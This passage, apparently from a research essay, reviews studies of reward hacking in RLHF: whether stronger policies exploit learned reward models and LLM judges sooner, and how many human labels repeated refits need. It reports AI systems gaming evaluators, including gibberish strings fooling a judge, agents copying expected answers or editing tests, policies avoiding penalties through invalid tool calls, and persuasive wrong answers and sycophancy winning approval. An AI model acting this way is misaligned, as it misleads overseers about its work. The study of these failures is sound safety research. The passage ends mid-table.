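Karpathy told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he and his colleagues were training a model on math problems, with a language model as the judge, when the scores suddenly jumped to nearly perfect. The policy had learned to start a solution normally and then write "dhdhdhdh", which the judge scored as certainly correct. Developers can add that string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy said the retrained judge will still have infinitely many errors of this kind. He estimated that training against such a judge works for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

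That estimate is too low for some judges. Those that Ye and Benton fine-tuned on expert critiques stayed useful for hundreds of steps. Karpathy himself thought exploits would probably become harder to find after a few rounds of repair, though he wasn't sure.

The game of Go provides a longer test of repeated repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), which Gleave co-supervised, Tseng, McLean and colleagues alternated between training an attacker to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and training KataGo to resist the attacker. After nine rounds, KataGo won the great majority of games against every attacker it had trained against. The researchers then trained a new attacker with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. The new attacker won 81% of games against the defended program when it searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

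The new attack was a variation on the old one, which captures a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. People find the variations similar and about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to stop each one without learning what they had in common. The repair gave partial protection, because the new attacker needed more training to succeed when KataGo searched more deeply.

In other fields too, models remain vulnerable after adversarial training, which deliberately trains them on attacks against them. Gleave asked why RLHF should do any better when it trains on such attacks only incidentally.

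One answer is that RLHF doesn't need to, because an ordinary policy isn't trying to break the reward model. The Go attacker can only win by finding a weakness, whereas a policy in RLHF can also raise its score by doing better work. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured how much difference this makes. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy specifically to attack a reward model, using a second reward model as a check. Whenever the target's score $r_1$ for an output was above the usual level for that prompt, the attacker received

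$$r_1(x, y) - \lambda\, r_2(x, y)$$

where $r_2$ is the second model's score and $\lambda$ is usually greater than 1. The attacker therefore looked for outputs that the target liked and the second model strongly disliked. More than 80% of its attacks succeeded against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of the winning outputs had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

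In a simulated version, where a gold model defined the true reward, the attacker succeeded on all the test prompts. The researchers also trained an ordinary policy for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. For only about 8% of prompts, it produced an output that the reward model wrongly preferred. A reward model can therefore have errors on almost every prompt while ordinary training encounters relatively few of them. A more capable policy or a longer run might encounter more.

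To repair the reward models, Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 comparisons per round between an attack and an ordinary output. They always marked the ordinary output as better, so they needed no new human labels. After two rounds their attack no longer worked, and policies could train for three times as many steps without exploiting the reward model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar benefits from adversarial training. Policies trained against its hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point, and a language model rated their answers better than those of policies trained against ordinary reward models.

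Two rounds may have seemed enough here, when nine were not enough in Go, because the attack on reward models only finds outputs on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any error that both make. Its failure doesn't prove that the repaired model is free of exploits, and the first premise remains plausible. But tripling the number of steps between refits is the kind of improvement that Greenblatt's argument needs, since he never expected a reward model without errors.

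### Four kinds of stronger optimizer

The second premise is that more capable policies reach errors in fewer steps. A "stronger optimizer" may mean one that trains for more steps, searches more widely, is more skilled at the task, or knows more about how the evaluator works. Each of these has different consequences for labeling.

Running more training steps per week moves the policy further in that week, so if labels arrive at a fixed weekly rate, each label has to cover more training. This supports the claim that optimization grows faster than the supply of labels (premise 3), and it makes it matter whether training waits for labels (premise 4). It doesn't support premise 2, because running more steps doesn't make an exploit appear at an earlier step.

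A wider search means sampling more outputs at each step. Suppose the policy produces a certain exploit once in 100,000 outputs. R1-Zero's training used 512 outputs per step, so the exploit would appear about once every 195 steps. With ten times as many outputs per step, it would appear about once every 20 steps. This supports premise 2, and also premise 3, because the same number of labels would cover a tenth as large a share of the outputs. But a wider search also finds rare good outputs sooner.

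A skilled policy can write things that a weaker one can't, such as a convincing proof with one subtle gap, and some of these will be exploits. But it can also earn high scores honestly. In the example of the three summaries, a policy that could write honest summaries worth 5 points would have had little to gain from the padded one, which scored 4. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether skill supports premise 2. In those by Gao and colleagues, policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Skill more clearly makes outputs harder for people to judge, but that causes labeling error, not prediction error.

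The most direct support for premise 2 is that a policy can have information about the evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* distinguishes this information from the computing available to an exploiter. An exploiter may have only general information about how evaluators work, be able to query this one, or have its full code and weights. In ordinary RLHF, training reveals the reward model's preferences only through scores on individual outputs. But a language model trained on text about reward models may already have learned that many of them overrate long, confident answers. It can then produce such answers early in training instead of finding them by trial and error.

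This kind of knowledge also makes refits less effective. A refit corrects particular outputs, but the next reward model comes from the same process and may share the general weakness. In the nine rounds of Go, each attacker started from the previous one and inherited its strategy, which helps explain how the attackers kept finding new variations. Such attackers support premise 1 as well as premise 2.

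### Labels and computing since 2023

The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown very quickly. Khatri and colleagues put the increase between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 at more than tenfold. xAI reported using ten times as much for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, Palazzolo saw this as further evidence of a shift away from pretraining. Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold between two versions of its coding model released a few months apart.

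Spending on human data has also grown. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* cites a forecast that revenue at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, would rise from about $870 million in 2024 to $2 billion in 2025. Mercor, a competitor that hires subject experts to train and test AI models, doubled its annualized revenue from $1 billion to $2 billion in four months of 2026. It pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Mercor reached a $20 billion valuation in November, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

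Doubling every four months would mean growing eightfold in a year, which is not far behind the growth in computing. But one company can grow by taking business from others, so Mercor's revenue probably overstates the growth of the whole market. The computing figures also overstate the need for labels, because larger models and longer outputs use more computing without adding to the number of outputs. Partway through R1-Zero's training, for example, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. Longer answers may, however, take more time to judge.

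Spending on human data also pays for work other than judging the current policy's outputs. Experts write problems, model answers and rubrics, which don't go out of date when the policy changes. Khatri and colleagues trained on about 52,000 math problems with known answers. Their longest run on an 8-billion-parameter model lasted 7,400 steps. At their usual 768 outputs per step, that run produced about 5.7 million outputs, and a program could grade all of them without new human judgments. A preference label, by contrast, covers only one comparison. The revenue figures show that companies can buy far more expert work than in 2023, but they don't show how much of that work goes into updating reward models.

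Even if the number of labels grows more slowly than optimization, each label may be more useful, as in Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving. Developers can also get labels from AI. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons, each judged four times by another of its language models. More computing can produce more of these labels, but developers then have to ask whether the AI's judgments are right.

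Users are another source of feedback, and they supply more of it as a product spreads. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model into rewards. Cursor can release an updated version as often as every five hours, so the data comes from the model being trained or a nearly identical one. In a randomized comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the updated model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

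Cursor's policy still found exploits. The company at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The policy learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the low reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both habits and changed the reward.

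Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to arrive less often as agents take on longer tasks. Today a user usually reacts within an hour of an edit, but an agent that works alone for several hours gets one reaction at the end. That reaction may be more informative because it concerns finished work. Still, greater capability directly reduces the supply of labels in this way, which supports premise 3 better than the revenue figures do.

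### How far 10,000 labels a week would go

Suppose a refit takes 1,500 labels and a company collects 10,000 labels a week, enough for 6.7 refits. Suppose also that its computers could run 20,000 training steps a week if labels were unlimited. These figures are illustrative and based loosely on Ye and Benton's story-writing experiments.

| | Refit lasts 500 steps | Refit lasts 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
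| Steps per week that 10,000 labels support | 3,300 | 1,300 |
| Labels needed for 20,000 steps | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| Weeks needed to collect them | 6 | 15 |

The company can train 6 or 15 times faster than it can label, but that assumes a fast run of 20,000 steps a week. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps in about 198 hours, or roughly 8,800 steps a week. At that speed, the company would need 26,000 labels a week if each refit lasts 500 steps, or 66,000 if each lasts 200.

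A large developer could afford this many labels. If an expert earns $100 an hour and needs half an hour per label, 150,000 labels cost $7.5 million, which is less than Mercor pays its contractors in two days. The estimate assumes that human labels are as informative as those in the experiments, where a strong language model provided the labels and also wrote detailed critiques. If people's labels are noisier, each refit will need more of them.

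Ye and Benton's policy wrote 64 stories per step, so 1,500 labels would be enough to judge every story directly for about 23 steps. If a refit takes 1,500 labels and lasts fewer steps than that, the reward model saves no labels and is no longer worthwhile. Karpathy's estimate of 10 or 20 steps is just below 23. Gleave likewise said that if the reward model generalizes badly enough, developers might as well drop it and train on human feedback directly.

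### Waiting for labels

The main reply to this argument is that training can pause until the next reward model is ready. Ziegler and colleagues paused whenever their labels fell behind. In the illustration, the company would take 6 or 15 weeks instead of one to finish its 20,000 steps, and would spend more money, but the policy would never train against an outdated reward model.

Premise 4 is therefore a prediction about companies, and there is some evidence for it. Developers go to considerable trouble to avoid leaving computers idle even for short periods, so they will not like waiting for weeks. For example, Khatri and colleagues adopted a method in which some processors keep generating outputs while others update the policy. It reached about the same final performance as the more usual method but did so faster, largely because processors spent less time waiting.

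But the computers can do other work while the labelers catch up, such as training a different model. They could also train the same policy on tasks with checkable answers, though this may change its outputs on other tasks, and the company would then have to label the new outputs.

A company can also limit how long it trains against the reward model. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. It did not wait for better labels, so it gave up any improvement that a longer run with a more accurate reward model would have brought.

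Companies have a commercial reason to wait or stop when overoptimization makes a product visibly worse, as Greenblatt expects it usually will. Customers would complain about a story generator that put "galactic" in every story. The incentive is weaker when customers can't easily see the damage, for example if a research assistant becomes slightly more likely to overstate its evidence.

### How the cost might grow

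If training can wait for fresh labels, the argument depends on how quickly the delays grow as policies become more capable. If each new generation exploited a refitted reward model twice as fast as the one before, a refit that lasts 500 steps today would last about 16 after five generations. By then, labeling every output would be cheaper than refitting.

The most labels a run could need is one per output. For 20,000 steps of 64 outputs, that is 1.28 million labels, or $64 million at $50 each. With R1-Zero's 512 outputs per step, it is about $512 million. A rich company might be able to pay this, but it couldn't buy its way out of the delay. If each step has to wait half an hour for people to judge its outputs, 20,000 steps take almost 14 months, however many labelers work in parallel. Refitting the reward model every 200 steps needs only 100 such waits, or about two days. A reward model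 that generalizes even moderately well therefore saves a great deal of time as well as labels.

Gleave's most ambitious claim is that exploits could make the number of labels needed grow exponentially, while a reward model that generalized in the right way would need only linear growth. He gave no formula and didn't specify what the number would grow with, but a simple case shows the difference. Suppose an output can have 20 independent flaws, such as padding or false confidence. A reward model that learns to penalize each flaw wherever it occurs needs about 20 kinds of correction. One that learns only about the exact combinations it has seen could need a correction for each of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations.

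Real reward models fall between these two cases. KataGo's failure to recognize variations of one attack resembles the bad case. Bukharin and colleagues' experiments are closer to the good case, since adding about 1,000 comparisons per round worked. A policy doesn't visit every combination during training, so even a reward model that generalizes badly won't need all million corrections.

Theorists have found a different exponential in RLHF and a way to remove it. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that for all earlier methods with fresh labels, the known bounds on the number of labels needed grow exponentially with the range of the true reward. This comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose labelers compare the policy's answers with those of the starting model, and one answer is 8 points better than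 the starting model's while another is 9 points better. Over 10,000 comparisons each, the first would lose about three times and the second about once, so labelers would need tens of thousands of comparisons to tell reliably which is better. If labelers compared the two answers directly, the better one would win 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would be enough.

Their method therefore periodically replaces the comparison model with a recent version of the policy. It also rewards the policy for trying answers that might win comparisons. They prove that the number of labels then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, which earlier researchers had suspected was impossible. The result doesn't refute Gleave, since the exponential growth in his argument comes from how neural networks generalize, which the proof doesn't address. But it shows that a method can appear to need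 exponentially many labels because of how developers choose the comparisons.

The result also complicates the remedy for exploits that have spread to every output, which is to compare current outputs with those of an earlier policy. If the earlier policy is the starting model and the current policy is much better, current outputs will win nearly all of those comparisons even though they contain the exploit. Developers would do better to compare against the most recent version of the policy from before the exploit appeared.

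## Do more capable policies exploit reward errors sooner?

The steep growth in labels that Gleave fears depends partly on whether a more capable policy reaches a reward model's errors in fewer training steps. Researchers can test this by keeping the reward fixed and changing the policy. Two early experiments of this kind support different conclusions.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks on these rewards, the largest at least a hundred times bigger than the smallest, and then measured the true reward. For five of the nine rewards, larger networks got a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt.

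One of the four was the on-ramp exploit that Laidlaw and colleagues also saw in a policy rewarded for average speed. Smaller networks merged their car onto the highway, and only those above a certain size learned to block the ramp. This change was hard to predict from the trend among the smaller networks.

Other forms of capability had similar effects. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic, and better information about infections lowered it slightly in the pandemic. But when Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid player for surviving with as few shots as possible, larger networks flew more skillfully, survived longer and scored more points in the real game.

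These comparisons show the result at the end of training but not how quickly training reached it. The rewards were also fixed formulas with deliberate flaws, so they provide little evidence about how errors are distributed in a reward model trained on labels.

Gao and colleagues did use learned reward models. Their two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the reward model overestimated both by almost the same amount. The larger policy moved less far from its starting point in the same number of steps, so it probably took more steps to peak. But Gao and colleagues warn that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for policies that are.

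The two results are compatible if capability matters only when the weaker policy cannot carry out the exploit at all. In the traffic task, a tiny policy network may be unable to learn when to stop on the ramp, but both of Gao and colleagues' policies could already write answers that were too long.

### Two policies and eight judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested two explanations for how fast a policy learns to fool a judge. The pace might depend on the capability gap, meaning how far the judge is ahead of the policy, or on the judge's own accuracy. The gap explanation would support the premise, because every improvement in the policy shrinks the judge's lead.

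The policies were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller model solved 33% of held-out grade-school math problems and the larger solved 61%. Eight other language models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, served as judges and stayed fixed during training. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution's final answer was right. Wang trained 12 combinations of policy and judge two to four times each, for 150 to 250 steps per run, without a KL penalty.

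For each combination, Wang first set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct solutions. If the judge accepted a share $f_0$ of the wrong solutions at the start and a share $f$ later, the *fooled fraction* is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

The 7B Qwen judge, for example, accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong solutions at the start, so $h$ reaches 0.5 when the judge accepts 58% of them. The *onset* is the first step at which $h$ is at least 0.5 in two consecutive five-step windows. Wang also calculated the onset for a threshold of 0.3. The *depth* is the value of $h$ over steps 101 to 150.

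Judge accuracy and policy accuracy need a common scale before anyone can subtract them. Wang measured the judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, and defined the gap as

$$\log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1 - \text{AUC}} - \log\frac{\text{policy accuracy}}{1 - \text{policy accuracy}}$$

The experiment crosses policies with judges, so a combination with a weaker judge can still have the larger gap. The 3B Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.844 on the 0.5B policy's solutions, with a gap of 2.40. The 7B judge was more accurate on the 1.5B policy's solutions, with an AUC of 0.873, but the gap was only 1.49 because that policy was much better at math. Despite the larger gap, the 0.5B policy exploited the 3B judge's errors after about 26 steps, while the 1.5B policy took about 90 steps, 3.5 times as long, to exploit the 7B judge's. If the gap determined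 how soon a judge failed, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. The 3B judge also failed more deeply, with a depth of 0.82 compared with 0.41. A second pair of combinations, also chosen in advance, gave the same result with a smaller difference, 19 steps compared with 37.

These pairs are evidence against the gap explanation, but they change the judge and the policy together. Comparing the two policies under the same judge tests the premise about capability more directly. The table gives the average onset in steps.

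| Judge | 0.5B policy, $h \geq 0.3$ | 1.5B policy, $h \geq 0.3$ | 0.5B policy, $h \geq 0.5$ | 1.5B policy, $h \geq 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 14 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| Qwen 3B | 17 | 23 | 26 | 37 |
| Llama 3B | 19 | 34 | 39 | 46 |
| Qwen 7B | 49 | 45 | 192 | 90 |

Under three of the four judges, the more capable policy took longer to reach both thresholds, though some of these differences are within the noise. With the 7B judge, the two policies were about equal at the lower threshold, but the larger one reached the higher threshold about twice as fast. That difference counted as an effect of the policy under Wang's preregistered rule, but he rejects that reading, with good reason. Exploitation of this judge leveled off near $h = 0.4$, so only one of the four runs with the smaller policy crossed 0.5, and the 192-step figure is a statistical estimate.

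The comparison might still have been unfair to the larger policy, since the problems it gets wrong are harder. Wang therefore looked only at 324 problems that both policies had failed in every early sample. The larger policy showed no clear advantage on these problems either.

Depth depended more clearly on the judge. Across the 12 combinations, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap, though the second could be chance. For onset, neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. Twelve combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Within each family of models, larger judges were harder to exploit, consistent with the finding in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that weakening a frozen judge speeds up exploitation. Across families, size alone predicted depth poorly. For the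 0.5B policy, the depth was 0.37 with the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 with an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 with a 7B OLMo judge.

### When the reward is the correct answer

The policies mostly learned to write fluent but wrong solutions. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1. Among 220 such solutions that Wang checked, the most common fault was a wrong plan for solving the problem, followed by arithmetic errors.

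Judges accepted more and more solutions, but average accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any combination. With the smallest OLMo judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

The lack of improvement could mean that the training was too short to teach any math, so Wang repeated it with a reward for correct answers. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. So the judges' rewards explain why the larger policy didn't improve, but not necessarily why the smaller one didn't.

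At this scale, greater skill delayed exploitation somewhat but did not prevent it, even though a skilled policy could in principle rely less on exploits by earning high scores with correct solutions. The control showed that the 1.5B policy could get better at solving problems correctly within 150 steps, yet training against the judges produced no detectable improvement. Convincing wrong solutions were apparently easier to learn than correct ones.

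These results may not carry over to much larger models. The policies were tiny by current standards, all the problems were school mathematics, and each judge answered without reasoning first. The 12 combinations share judges and policies, so the true intervals are wider than reported.

The most important gap is that the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy is far more capable than its judge. Only one judge was smaller than the policy it evaluated, a 0.6B Qwen model from a newer generation, paired with the 1.5B policy. It lasted about as long as the 1.5B Qwen judge at the lower threshold (18 steps compared with 17) and somewhat longer at the higher one. But it solved 58.5% of the problems itself, almost as many as the policy, and its family and prompt format also differed.

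### Larger policies, other tasks

The best evidence that more capable policies exploit reward errors sooner comes from story writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against two 4-billion-parameter judges. One judge reasoned in writing before choosing the better of two stories, and the other chose immediately. A 32-billion-parameter model, trained to predict which stories Reddit users had voted for, stood in for the true reward.

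With the reasoning judge, stories from the two smallest policies improved until about step 460, near the end of the run. The 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130, and both then got worse. For the 4B policy, the judge's rating kept rising after the peak while the true reward fell sharply.

The pattern disappeared with the other judge. The 8B policy kept improving until step 450 and reached the highest true reward of any combination in the study, so a larger policy doesn't peak early with every judge. Low accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't explain the early peak with the reasoning judge either, because that judge was the more accurate of the two.

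Raychev and colleagues ran each combination once, so the exact peaks may be partly due to chance. The model that defined the true reward chose without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the judge that also chose without reasoning. A different language model compared the best stories from training with each kind of judge and did not clearly favor either set.

Among the policies trained with the reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked early but had the best stories at its peak. It improved faster as well as failing sooner, so a reward model can fail after fewer steps yet produce more improvement in those steps. That improvement matters as much as the number of steps when estimating the cost of labels.

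An experiment with larger policies found that the more capable ones did not exploit reward errors sooner. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers asked three much stronger models whether the answers deserved the credit they had newly received on individual criteria.

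At each of the three policy sizes, all three stronger models rejected about 39% of the new credits at the first check, and this share had risen by about 25 points by the last check. Changing the judge made a much bigger difference than changing the policy size. When the 7B policy trained against a stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise.

The training setup can affect when exploitation begins as much as the policy does. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analyzed 325 training runs on coding problems with deliberate loopholes in the tests, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the solutions used a loophole. Policies that exploited the tests more often before training did not always reach onset earlier. More attempts per problem brought onset forward, which is consistent with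 a wider search finding exploits sooner. Arranging the problems from easy to hard made exploitation worse, while a better order of the same problems let training run almost twice as long before onset. This effect is about as large as the biggest differences between policy sizes in Wang's experiment, so comparisons of policies are hard to interpret unless everything else stays the same.

Deng and colleagues also trained a simulator on ten runs of the 0.6B model. Using only samples taken from the 4B model before its training began, the simulator predicted when exploitation would typically start in that model to within about 11%. In this setting, at least, exploitation spread in the larger model much as it had in the smaller one. The result may not extend to learned reward models or stronger policies, because the loopholes were in test programs and the 4B model is still small.

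*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports results that resemble the sudden changes Pan and colleagues found. By the end of reinforcement learning, a 1.5B model exploited its evaluator in 8% of cases, while 7B to 8B base models from three families did so in 45% to 50%. The small model had also learned little about what the evaluator would accept. This supports the view that exploiting an evaluator's errors depends more on knowledge of the evaluator than on general skill.

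However, larger models sometimes exploit reward errors less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this pattern, though even a 32B model with the better of two rewards exploited it at a rate of 11.9%. For methods that train directly on comparisons, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. Weaker policies may therefore exploit crude errors more than stronger ones do.

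### Why finished models don't settle it

Benchmarks of finished coding models might seem to contradict the premise. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write 30 substantial programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that tested those features in combination. A program that passes the first set but fails the second satisfies the visible tests but not the specification. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs.

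The difference between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was smaller for models that did better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the difference was smaller because stronger models wrote better programs, which passed more of the hidden tests. This doesn't show that stronger models were slower or less able to find exploits.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents hard programming problems and the files used to test their solutions, so the agents could easily copy the expected answers or change the tests. They found no significant trend in cheating over time across developers, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that stronger models may now cheat on harder tasks instead, which would not show up on a fixed benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes this more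 plausible because most of the models tested there cheated more as tasks got harder.

Gabor and colleagues also used nine problems with faulty tests, most of which rejected valid answers. OpenAI's Codex agent copied expected answers into its code on four of these nine problems, but on only one of 145 ordinary problems. An agent has little reason to cheat on a problem it can solve, so its behavior on solvable problems is weak evidence of what it would do on others.

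Neither benchmark measures how fast a policy learns to exploit a reward, because the models' weights stay fixed during the test. The agents are also scored by a set of tests rather than a learned reward model, and no one updates the tests in response to what the agents do. The models differ in much more than capability. Their developers may have trained some of them specifically not to cheat, and a low cheating rate could be the result of a great deal of labeling. The dispute is about how much labeling is needed, so a low rate in a finished model is consistent with either position.

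### The narrower premise and the missing experiment

More capable policies do not generally exploit reward errors in fewer training steps. With a fixed learned reward or judge, a larger policy reached the errors clearly sooner only in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, and only with one of the two judges. However, a more capable policy can sometimes use exploits that a weaker one would not find in any practical amount of training. A reward model that worked for one generation of policies may therefore fail for the next, and experience with the earlier generation may not reveal the problem.

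This narrower premise supports Gleave's argument less than the original does. It gives developers a reason to check each new policy against fresh labels instead of assuming that last year's labeling schedule is still enough. But once a newly available exploit is common, it still appears in the policy's samples, and labelers who recognize it can correct it. The narrower premise doesn't imply that each generation needs several times as many labels as the one before.

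Experiments that enlarge only the policy may also exaggerate the problem, because developers can enlarge the reward model too. In Raychev and colleagues' study, when judges chose immediately, a 4B policy did better after training against a 14B judge than against a 4B one. Larger reward models can therefore offset at least some of the effect of larger policies.

Resolving the dispute requires an experiment that varies the policy's capability while refitting the reward model on labels collected at a fixed rate. No published study appears to have done this by early December 2026. Wolf and colleagues refitted their reward model in every round but trained only one size of policy, citing Gao and colleagues' comparison of two sizes to support that choice. Wang and Raychev and colleagues varied the policy but never refitted the judge.

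Researchers could take four or five policies from one model family and train each with, say, 1,500 new labels for every 500 steps. A model stronger than all the policies would supply the labels and define the true reward, which keeps labeling error out of the comparison. The researchers would then repeat the runs with progressively fewer labels until the true reward stopped rising. This would give the lowest labeling rate at which each policy's true reward still rises, and the true improvement per label. The runs would need the same training settings and several random seeds. A second series, in which the reward model grows along with the policy, would be closer to what developers do.

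Gao and colleagues assume that each refit restores the reward model's original accuracy and that distances, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, add up from round to round. They use their formula to predict that the distance at which the true reward peaks is proportional to the number of rounds. If policy size does not affect the formula's constants, as their own comparison suggests, a more capable policy needs no more refits than a weaker one to travel the same distance.

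Results from Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge suggest a much less favorable outcome. The judge's useful life fell from about 320 steps to 130 when the policy doubled in size, so a developer who refitted it at each peak would need about 2.5 times as many labels for the same number of steps. If every further doubling had the same effect, five doublings would multiply the labels needed by about 90. But this estimate extrapolates far beyond two training runs, and the results from the judge that chose immediately don't support it.

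## When the labels themselves are wrong

A developer who could afford 90 times as many labels would still need labelers who can tell good work from bad.

More labels can't fix the labelers' own mistakes. Suppose the same labelers could judge every output for free, as soon as the policy writes it. Developers wouldn't need a reward model, so there would be no prediction error, and the labels would always keep up with the policy. But the policy would still train on what these people approve of, including their mistakes.

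### A persuasive wrong answer

Suppose a question has a plain correct answer, a persuasive wrong answer and an obviously wrong one. Labelers spot the flaw in the persuasive answer 25% of the time and then reject it. When they miss the flaw, they prefer the persuasive answer to the correct one 80% of the time because it is better argued. The persuasive answer therefore wins 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of its comparisons with the correct one, while the obviously wrong answer wins 10%. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these rates into scores. The last two columns show the optimal policy under a strong KL penalty ($\beta = 0.5$, mild training) and a weak one ($\beta = 0.1$, strong training).

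| | Score | Start | Mild training | Strong training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correct answer | 0 | 70.0% | 85.8% | 19.5% |
| Persuasive wrong answer | 0.41 | 5.0% | 13.8% | 80.5% |
| Obviously wrong answer | −2.20 | 25.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Win rate against the plain correct answer | | 40.5% | 51.2% | 58.0% |

Mild training removes nearly all the obvious errors, so accuracy rises. After that, the policy can gain approval only by replacing correct answers with persuasive wrong ones, and accuracy falls below 20%. The win rate rises throughout, so a developer who looked only at the labels would see steady improvement. Overoptimizing a reward model produces the same rise and fall, but here the scores match the labelers' preferences exactly.

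When each label is more likely to be wrong than right, collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A single comparison between the plain answer and the persuasive one has a 40% chance of favoring the correct answer. The chance that most comparisons favor it is 25% with 11 comparisons and 2% with 101.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general formula for this effect. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. If a share $p$ of the starting policy's outputs has some trait, optimal training changes that share by

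$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over outputs with the trait, $m_0$ is the average over the others, and $Z$ is the average over all outputs. For the persuasive answer under strong training, this is 0.05 × 0.95 × (57.7 − 0.7) / 3.58, or about 75 percentage points.

When optimization is weak, the trait spreads only if outputs that have it score higher on average. When optimization is strong, a few very high-scoring outputs can determine the result. Wrong answers in the example first become rarer and then take over because most of them score badly, but the persuasive ones score best of all. Shapira and colleagues trace the high scores for sycophantic answers to bias in the labelers' preferences. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing. Developers can use such a penalty only for a fault they already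 know about and can detect.

### Real evaluators with limited time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter language model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Correctness was known in both tasks, because people with no time limit had determined the right answers to the reading questions and each program was run against an average of 34 tests.

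For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to human evaluations of similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. They had too few human evaluations of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

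Then 35 experienced readers judged answers from before and after training. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. No evaluator knew which model had produced an output.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
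|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
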